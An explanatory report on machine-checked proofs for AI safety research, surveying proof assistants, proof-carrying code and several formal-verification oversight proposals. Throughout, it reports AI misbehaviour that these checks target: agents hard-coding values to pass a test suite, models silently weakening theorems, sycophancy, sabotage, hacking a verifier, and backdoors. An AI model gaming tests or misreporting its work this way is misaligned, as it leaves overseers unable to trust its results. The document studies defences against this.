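# Verified safety research assistants: what it would take to check an AI's safety arguments by machine

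## What is a verified safety research assistant, and why would anyone want one?

A verified safety research assistant is an AI system that does AI safety research and delivers its results with proofs that a small program can check. The hope is that people could use the assistant's work without having to trust the assistant. It is still a proposal, but AI systems already do safety research and write long proofs that machines check.

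This work contributes to safety arguments, which are structured cases, based on evidence and assumptions, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. People currently judge these arguments mostly by reading them.

### Why reading the work is not enough

Language models produce text faster than anybody can read it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) reports that colleagues in one university lab had noticed that people skim the output, trust it and move on, and that some students were sure they had found something they could not explain. This is an anecdote from a single lab, but the difference in speed exists everywhere.

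Speed would matter less if the assistant were reliable. In an essay on using AI to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ways it might be unreliable. An assistant may be sycophantic and tell its readers what they would like to hear. It may "hack" its reward by getting round the tests meant to measure its work. If it has aims of its own, it might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas.

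Something like the reward-hacking case has already happened in ordinary programming. Anthropic used a team of AI agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, and the result could compile several widely used databases. But according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), the agents had hard-coded some values to satisfy the test suite. De Moura created the proof software Lean, so he has a stake in proof software being the remedy, but his claim about the compiler is specific.

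When people read a human colleague's result, they usually also know something about the colleague, such as that she is honestly trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so people have to rely more on the output itself. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods (those of mathematics and logic). He worries most about conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking and arguing. Formal methods are less central to his account than experiment, and he thinks any adequate safety argument is partly conceptual. An assistant that produces proofs would therefore help with only part of the problem.

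### Hard to find, easy to check

Mathematicians have a way to accept a result from somebody unreliable. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement takes one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof takes hundreds of pages. If somebody writes both in a suitable language, a program can check the proof, so a human needs to check only the statement.

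A suitable language is one with exact rules of grammar and inference. A formal statement is a claim in such a language, and a formal proof is a derivation so exact that a program can check every step. People write both in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with a proof from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the official tutorial:

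```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The top line is the formal statement that, for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The bottom line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts a proof of q from h, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins the two, in that order, into a proof of "q and p". To check the theorem, Lean works out what the bottom line proves and compares it with the top line, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Swapping `And.right` and `And.left` would make the bottom line a proof of "p and q", which doesn't match the top line, so Lean would reject the theorem.

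The kernel, the small core of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, makes this comparison. Lean is a large program, but de Moura puts its kernel at a few thousand lines and treats everything else, including the AI, as untrusted.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, but this guarantee depends on what the user assumes. The Lean tutorial demonstrates this with an axiom declaring that a contradiction is true. The axiom makes it possible to prove 1 = 0 in one step, and the kernel accepts the proof because the step is correct. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the kernel, the logic, any added axioms and the wording of the statement.

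Finding a proof is a different kind of task from checking one. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026), a post by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, recounts this history. It follows that even the shortest proof of a statement can be vastly longer than the statement itself. Suppose some computable function f gave an upper limit f(n) on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement of n symbols. A program could then decide whether a statement has a proof by running the checker on every string up to that length. Since no program can decide this, no such f exists. A failed search therefore reveals little, because the proof may be slightly longer than those tried or may not exist, but once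 a proof is found, by whatever means, anyone can check it.

Mathematicians already treat AI-assisted results in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI and a group around the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster both announced results on the equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that both relied heavily on Lean. Buckmaster's group released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its check had not finished.

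### From Automath to proof-carrying code

The idea predates any AI that could use it. In *The design of Automath*, de Bruijn dates the start of his system to 1967, at Eindhoven in the Netherlands. Automath was a language for writing mathematics so that a computer could verify it. To test it, his colleague L.S. van Benthem Jutting translated an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, following Landau in every detail, and the computers of the early 1970s checked it. The length of the formal text and the checking time grew in proportion to the length of the original, whereas in a badly designed system they would have grown far faster.

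De Bruijn, in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, compares an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a proof checker to a student, who must follow whatever material is given. He expected the student to be most useful for arguments too long for one person to grasp, especially if a group "possibly of both people and machines" had produced them. He did not expect an absolute guarantee, since hardware and compilers can also fail. When people asked whether a checker could verify its own correctness, he replied that a storyteller who swears to be telling the truth should not reassure anyone, and that support should come from somebody else. By the same reasoning, someone or something other than the AI should certify its research.

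Later designers took two routes, which Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the full proof so that a small independent program can recheck it. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s to save memory, discards the proof steps and relies on a protected core that alone can create theorems. A sceptic then has to trust that core, because there is no stored proof to check elsewhere. Paulson, who built Isabelle, defends the LCF design and thinks it smacks of paranoia to protect a proof assistant against people who tamper with it. In 2022 that was a fair view of human users, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, now classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest checks.

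Proof-carrying code brought the idea closest to what a safety assistant would need. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how the core of an operating system could run a program from an untrusted source at full speed. Their answer has these steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, a formal account of what the program may do.
2. The producer computes from the program a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program keeps to the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.
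3. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks the proof against it.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs with no further supervision.

A safety policy is one form of specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. One of Necula and Lee's examples concerns a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. With r₀ as the address of the entry, the core of their specification is

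rd(r₀) ∧ rd(r₀ ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rₘ, r₀) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r₀ ⊕ 8))

where rd and wr mark addresses that are safe to read and to write, r₀ ⊕ 8 is the address of the data word, and sel(rₘ, r₀) is the tag stored in memory at r₀. The proof must show that every read and write in the program falls within these permissions.

Because the receiver recomputes the formula, a producer cannot substitute a proof of something easier. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and when it does not, the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula observes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that a digital signature is weaker protection, since it shows only who wrote the code, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic, and the receiver took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check each proof. *A Trustworthy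 Proof Checker* describes a later system whose whole trusted base was fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

The obstacle was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters but considered the general problem one of the most serious barriers to practical use. AI has made this easier. For example, the CertiRocq developer watched an AI agent write a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

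### Three meanings of "verified"

People use "verified" to mean three different things. The weakest is that the proof is valid, which the kernel establishes by checking that every step follows from the axioms by the rules.

A stronger claim is that the formal statement captures what people had in mind. No kernel can check this, because the intention is expressed only in ordinary language or not written down at all. De Moura reports a result that shows how the two can differ. An AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. De Moura summarizes this as always holding, at every compression level, but the formal statement covers only data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, a limit the AI added to get its proof through. De Moura mentions the limit and expects such restrictions to disappear. Still, a reader who stopped at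 the summary would believe slightly more than the machine had checked. The equation also doesn't require the data to get smaller, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it.

An untrusted author may leave such gaps deliberately. The CertiRocq developer warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, although he argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof.

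The strongest meaning is that the system itself is safe. A valid proof of a faithful statement can still fall short of this, because it describes a simplified world. Necula and Lee deliberately left the processor's timing and cache out of their description, since a complete one would have been too complex to trust. This was reasonable for their packet filters, but de Moura describes a case where timing matters. An AI rewrites an encryption library and the code passes every test, but one branch depends on bits of the secret key, so anyone who measures the running time can learn about the key. A proof of memory safety would not reveal this flaw, while trying to prove that the running time is independent of the key would, but only if someone had thought to ask for that proof.

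Paulson holds that a formal definition can never fit the real world exactly, and complains that computer security researchers have often chosen their formal models to favour the result they wanted. Miranda is far more hopeful and thinks mathematics can express most of what people care about, including love. Even if he is right, somebody still has to write the expression correctly, so Paulson's objection still applies. De Moura adds a political difficulty. The specification of an AI safety monitor encodes values, and making it formal and public lets people inspect it but doesn't settle who should decide what it contains.

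### The secret key

Suppose an AI research assistant has studied a language model M and reports: "Model M never reveals the secret key K to a user." K could be a long random password that the operator put in M's instructions so that M can log in to a database. The report includes a formal proof, which the kernel accepts. What has the machine checked?

A proof checker cannot check the English sentence "Model M never reveals the key." Somebody first has to translate it into mathematics, perhaps as "for every input x in a set X, the output M(x) does not contain the string K." "Model M" might then mean the trained network alone, or the network together with the software that runs it, the random choices in its output and the tools it can use. "Never" might cover all inputs up to some length in a single conversation, or a thousand conversations in which a user collects the key one character at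 a time. "Reveals" is even harder to define. A model that writes the key backwards satisfies this definition, and so does one that confirms a user's correct guesses or whose response time depends on the key. Once somebody has settled these definitions, the proof still has to hold for every input in X, on a network that may contain billions of numbers.

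## What has been proposed, and how would each proposal work?

Four proposals come close to a verified safety research assistant. They differ in whether the AI hands over a proof alone, a program with a proof attached, a trained system with a safety certificate, or ordinary code that people then audit.

### An AI that only does mathematics

The most cautious proposal confines the AI to formal logic. People write a formal statement, the AI returns a formal proof, and a kernel checks the proof. The forum post *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* explains how such a system might help with research on AI itself.

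The AI starts from the axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians can build nearly all of mathematics. People add definitions but no proofs. To introduce the gradient of a function, for example, somebody defines it in terms of limits, then defines limits, then the real numbers, and so on down to the axioms. The AI trains by generating random well-formed statements and trying to prove or disprove them. Computer programs are mathematical objects too, so people can define a programming language in the same way. The AI can then try to prove whether a given program will do a given thing.

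The proposal also has the AI do more than prove what people ask. Researchers give it a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it, along with many short theorems that can be proved about those programs. Most of these theorems would be worthless, so the researchers discard any that hold even for trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and any that can be proved in only a few lines. They could also train a version of the AI one-tenth the size and discard whatever it can prove. People then read what is left, hoping for insights into how to design AI.

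The scheme's safety depends partly on the AI knowing little about human psychology, physics or the computer it runs on. An AI trained only on formal logic learns little about these subjects, so it has little to manipulate anyone with. Language models lack this protection because they learn from human writing. The contributor still warns strongly against running the programs, and advises against even installing software that could run them. This is sensible, since a program with many proved properties can still be dangerous because of another property. The contributor doesn't consider the scheme foolproof, and says only that in its last stage people would use the insights to do "something".

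Such an AI might find a small program design in which a secret provably cannot affect the output. It would prove nothing directly about whether a language model M ever reveals a secret key K, and people would then have to work out whether they could build a useful AI using that design.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI to build the systems that people use and to prove each one safe. They start from proof-carrying code, which requires somebody to discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. They leave the specification to people, with AI helping to notice missing requirements. AI does the rest, but it may not write the proof checker. The checker can be tiny, and they mention a 300-line one for Metamath, another formal proof language.

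They expect that the finished system will generally not be a neural network, and they admit that this is controversial. They think language models are too messy inside to verify. They value networks for being good at learning. A network's output varies smoothly with the numbers inside it, so a training program can calculate which way to adjust each number. In their view, this advantage disappears once training is over, and conventional software could then do the same job.

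Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to obtain that software. An AI could write it directly, much as a physicist can write down the laws of motion without knowing how her own brain predicts where a ball will land. Or a second AI could extract it from a trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. They worry that writing the software directly may require an AI as capable as a human, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. AI agents have since written verified compression and compiler code, but a language model's knowledge has no short specification like the one for a compression library.

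Safe software doesn't stop anyone from running unsafe software. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add "provably compliant hardware", which runs only code that comes with a valid proof, and "provable contracts", conditions that secure hardware checks before a device acts. Suppose a terrorist group wants to release an engineered virus. It needs an AI to design the virus, chips to run the AI, a machine to synthesise the DNA and drones to spread the virus. If each of these required a proof of safety first, the plan would fail at every stage. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys. All this would require global standards, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components don't exist yet.

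Their subtitle calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Their argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because a computer has only finitely many states, some course of events must violate any safety property that has no proof, and a clever enough AI may find that course of events.

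This is correct for a system that the axioms describe completely, but it only means that a proof exists. People also need to be able to find and store it. A device with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that covered them one by one could never be written down. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake.

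Their approach suggests a way to protect the secret key K. A small separate program could hold K and log in to the database for M, with a proof that nothing it sends to M depends on K. M would never see the key, so it couldn't reveal it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about a program's output is not enough if the program controls something physical. If an AI runs an electricity grid, for example, whether a command causes a blackout depends on the grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes including a mathematical description of the program's surroundings in the proof. The paper treats an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, who are among its 17 authors, as one member of a larger family.

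The authors' case against relying on tests is that a failed search for flaws proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could even plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They propose to replace or supplement testing with three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
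- The **specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. Ideally it produces a certificate, a piece of data that lets a simple program confirm a claim that was hard to establish.

In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, a rule for choosing each action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding an accident. The verifier calculates, estimates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

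The world model returns a set of distributions because some events have no known probability. Human behaviour is the main example. If the model can list everything a person might do, the verifier can check the specification for each possibility without anyone having to predict what the person will do.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification. Slightly simplified, it is

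P( there is a person v such that H₁(v) and not H₀(v) ) < 10⁻⁴

where H₁(v) means that v comes to harm with the AI in control, and H₀(v) means that v comes to harm in the same circumstances if the AI does nothing. The chance that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine must be below one in 10,000. Dalrymple offers this only as an illustration, but even so short a formula settles difficult questions. It treats harm to one person and harm to a million alike. It also ignores anyone who would have come to harm anyway, so if inaction would cause a blackout that injures a patient, the AI may injure that patient in any other way without breaking the rule.

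Dalrymple also describes how people and AI would produce the three components. He calls the arrangement a "gatekeeper", because no system gets into use without passing it. It begins with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of the day, and proceeds as follows:

1. Several copies of the model, limited to roughly human ability, help people to write the specification and the world model. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the groups concerned, while others question scientists and extract equations from papers and data.
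2. People review every proposed change, as programmers review code, and a database keeps the history.
3. A training process turns another copy, which may be far more capable than any human, into the system that will do the job. The process favours systems that are easy to verify.
4. An AI searches for a certificate that, for every starting condition the world model allows, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p%.
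5. A simple checker, which people have formally verified, examines the certificate. If the search turns up a case in which the system fails, that case goes back into training.
6. Once the certificate passes, representatives of the people affected decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
7. After deployment, monitors compare incoming data with the world model and flag anything that doesn't fit.

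One version of this scheme also verifies each action before the system takes it. A verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still bring everything to a safe state after the action. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The backup is needed because switching the AI off could itself be unsafe, for example if the AI were driving a car.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 3 for one doesn't correspond to level 3 for another.

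| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against scientific ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
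| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
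| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof that failure is impossible counts as level 9, and people don't need to read it because a short program can check it. A single system may mix levels. For example, engineers might prove facts about a sensor that hold in every possible world, but use a much weaker model of the people nearby.

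Some of the paper's examples are much more practical than others. One is translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that both programs behave alike and the new one lacks certain security flaws. Another is a medical agent whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and whose world model is a model of the human body. Nobody can yet write either in a form a verifier could use. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs makes those beliefs explicit.

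They expect AI to do most of the proving. One design they suggest, which resembles the forum contributor's, is an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and a growing library of formal facts, and so never learns to act in the world.

For the secret key, Guaranteed Safe AI would require much more than a statement about M's output. The world model would have to describe the users, the conversations they might have and what they could infer from them. The specification would then limit the probability that any user learns K.

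### Scalable formal oversight

Code needs a much simpler world model than a hospital does, and AI already writes a great deal of it. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (Von Hippel, 2026) concentrates on auditing AI-written code with formal methods. Von Hippel credits the name "scalable formal oversight" to Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono and uses it broadly enough to include Guaranteed Safe AI. He also has a commercial interest, because he is a co-founder of a company that works on autoformalisation, which means using AI to translate ordinary technical text into a formal language.

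The letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes the basic procedure. A user asks an AI for a calculator app, then asks it to prove that the app is reliable and has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A proof assistant checks the proof. Formal methods can also restrict an AI agent while it works, through a monitor that enforces precise rules about what the agent may access.

Von Hippel thinks the method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model. He thinks giving AI the right goals may be impossible, but an audit of the code works the same way whatever the AI's goals are. If people can express a safety requirement formally, they need to rely only on the formal method, not on statistics about how the model usually behaves.

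He is unusually open about the flaws:

- An AI confined to a "box" can still act through the people who use its output. Its code might satisfy every stated requirement and be dangerous in a way that nobody specified. Von Hippel considers this a serious risk of automated AI research, because influential research can steer a whole society.
- The AI might hack the verifier. He and a colleague, Quinn Dougherty, have been bombarding Lean with unusual inputs in search of a proof of a contradiction.
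- Many dangers have nothing to do with code. A proof that an app works won't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon.
- Proofs cost more than no safety system at all, so companies may not bother. With models that anyone can download, every user would need persuading.
- Even experts find specifications very hard to write. Von Hippel thinks that nobody has come close to solving this and that the whole programme probably depends on it.

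A reader of the post raised another problem, that better tools for writing secure code could make misaligned agents more capable. Von Hippel shares the concern. He expects AI to surpass people at programming within about two years anyway and would rather have some formal means of control by then, but he says he could be disastrously wrong.

His research agenda also includes the "sandbox", the restricted environment in which an agent runs. An agent may combine harmless-looking tools, such as a file viewer and a web page fetcher, into something much more powerful. He wants a theory that shows when a set of permissions crosses a threshold, such as letting agents communicate secretly.

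An auditor following this approach could put a filter between M and its users and prove that the filter blocks every message containing K. The proof would be fairly easy, but a message containing K backwards would still get through.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest funded attempt at any of these proposals is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. His 2024 thesis for the programme divided the work into three areas. The first would create a language for world models, specifications and certificates, with a checker. The second would adapt frontier models to write all of these and train systems that they could verify. The third would use a verified system for a valuable task, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials.

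Dalrymple also had a political aim, a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers would have reason to cooperate if this approach took less than 15 years to make superhuman AI safe to release and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

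The machine-learning part ended before its main phase began. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, since many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably not select a team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

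ARIA then changed the applications. One early team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA allowed such projects to finish but cancelled the planned second round and moved the focus to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AI behind it, so it offers little protection if dangerous models are openly available.

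Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, she gives two reasons for the new direction. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

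The tools are for "fleets" of AI agents that write formal proofs in parallel. Existing proof software was designed for human users, who work slowly and store their proofs as text. Ammann's team wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, keeps a record of failed attempts, and lets each agent work on its own copy. As agents take over the proving, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, so the team is also designing ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Another problem is how an outsider can tell that a proof concerns the system in use.

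Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and there is a precedent. In an earlier project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Ammann expects AI to make formal verification feasible for larger systems. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

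ARIA has thus moved part of the way from Guaranteed Safe AI towards scalable formal oversight. World models, certificates and neural controllers are still in the plan, but the first goal is now to verify software that AI writes, which is easier than verifying an AI. The change doesn't show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible, because ARIA stopped before testing one at scale. Ammann's approach assumes that people can use AI agents without trusting them blindly, yet she expects the benefit to depend on how aligned and reliable the agents are. She leaves this issue open, and it affects all four proposals.

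### The four proposals compared

Each proposal relies on a checker and on something that people wrote or approved and that no checker can confirm.

| Proposal | What the AI delivers | Who checks what | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mathematical AI | Proofs, and small programs with theorems about them | A kernel checks the proofs; people read the programs and theorems | The definitions, the kernel, and that the output is harmless to read |
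| Provably safe systems | Conventional software with a proof | Secure hardware checks the proof before running the software | The specification, the checker and the hardware |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Drafts of the world model and specification, a trained system and a certificate | People audit the drafts; a verified program checks the certificate | The world model, the specification, the checker and the monitors |
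| Scalable formal oversight | Code with proofs of stated properties | A proof assistant checks the proofs; monitors restrict running agents | The specification, the proof assistant and the sandbox |

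## How good is AI at writing machine-checked proofs?

By late 2026, AI could write machine-checked proofs about widely used software and about research mathematics. One of these proofs is five times as long as Lean's entire community library. All four proposals depend on this ability. Before AI had it, such proofs were very expensive to produce.

### The price of a proof before AI

The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines. Each line of C therefore took 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert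 work to verify.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would transform these economics because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Cases from early 2026 supported him. Paraskevopoulou, the CertiRocq developer who blogs as zoep, had an AI write all the code for her compiler proof, although it had the earlier human proof as a template. In her paper she gives the length as about 6,000 lines, which is lower than the figure in her blog post. She also writes in the post that Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move in less than a month.

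### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The scale of AI-written proofs increased in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash.

The tests already existed. Many projects use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests for open-source projects. When fuzzing finds no crash, people learn only that the inputs they tried were harmless. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim about every input up to a given size, as Lim and colleagues explain:

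1. A compiler combines the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, it also inserts checks that make the program crash as soon as it misuses memory or does something the language leaves undefined.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
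3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

In simplified form, the theorem for a compiled program B is

for every input x smaller than 64 MB and every environment e in E, run(B, x, e) ends normally

where E contains every response from the operating system, and every arrangement of memory, that the model allows. "Ends normally" rules out infinite loops as well as memory errors and failed assertions. Some fuzz tests check more than crashes. For example, a test may compress some data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. The theorem then covers that property too.

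The theorem is about compiled code because a processor runs machine instructions, not C. A proof about the C source would require trusting the compiler, since a faulty compiler can turn correct source into a faulty program. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that working on compiled code also lets one method cover many programming languages.

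RISC-V is much easier to describe formally than x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, but far fewer people use it. On an x86 laptop, the 123 libraries run as different machine code, which the theorems don't directly cover. This gap may narrow soon. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip announced a proof covering the complete run of an x86 Linux program, apparently the first published.

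### When a proof got stuck

A proof attempt can fail because the AI hasn't found the proof or because the theorem is false, which means some input makes the program crash or run forever. When Claude found such a bug, it patched the library. The software then generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved it.

The project found hundreds of bugs this way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

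Letting the AI change the code also gave it an easy way to cheat. A library that rejects every input never crashes, and the proof checker would accept a proof of that. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change. These safeguards are a useful precedent for a safety research assistant, because the proof checker alone would not have caught such cheating.

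### What the 239 theorems cover

The guarantee has exact limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- **Inputs:** The theorems cover inputs under 64 MB. Anyone can raise the limit, but they then need a new proof.
- **Machine:** The model describes one RISC-V machine that runs Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The program has a single thread, and all its code is in one file. Programs with several threads, code that loads while the program runs, and faulty hardware are outside the model.
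- **Entry points:** Each theorem covers one fuzz test. Other programs may use the same library differently.

Claude also failed on some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications Claude couldn't prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no changes. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

The limit on entry points is probably the most important in practice. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small invented library that reads data in chunks. Its fuzz test, slightly simplified, is

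```
h = h_open(in, n);
h_read(h, buf, 64);
h_close(h);
```

The library has a bug in `h_read`, which should never read more than the data that remains but compares the requested length with the total instead. The test reads only once, from the beginning, when the remaining data and the total are the same, so the theorem is true and an AI can prove it. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

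Real fuzz tests are narrow too. Lim and colleagues studied 29 of the libraries with public proofs and found that the tests use 22.1% of a library's functions on average, and only 6.5% for cJSON, a library for a common data format. They then had AI agents write broader tests, which turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. These tests use 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing the libraries with them revealed new bugs. So a library with a proof from this project may still have bugs that an ordinary program could trigger.

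The broader tests are also harder to prove. The AI can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls, so it has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. For a real library, the invariant may have to describe complicated structures in memory. Lim and colleagues have published the tests as a challenge, so others can also use them to measure future AI systems.

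### Proofs of more than crash-freedom

AI has also proved much richer properties. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code conforms to its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how standard Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and standard Python, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. OpenNET reports that the rest were known edge cases, but they amount to roughly 850 programs, so testing was still useful after the proof.

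A more ambitious case is Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of Signal's own code at the machine level. One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and nobody had altered the code to make it easier to verify.

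AI can also write the code together with its proof. For Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, language models wrote each algorithm directly in machine-level instructions for six types of processor. Lean proofs show that the code computes the right result and, unlike the proofs for De Moura's encryption library, that it runs in constant time, meaning that its timing doesn't depend on secret data.

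### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

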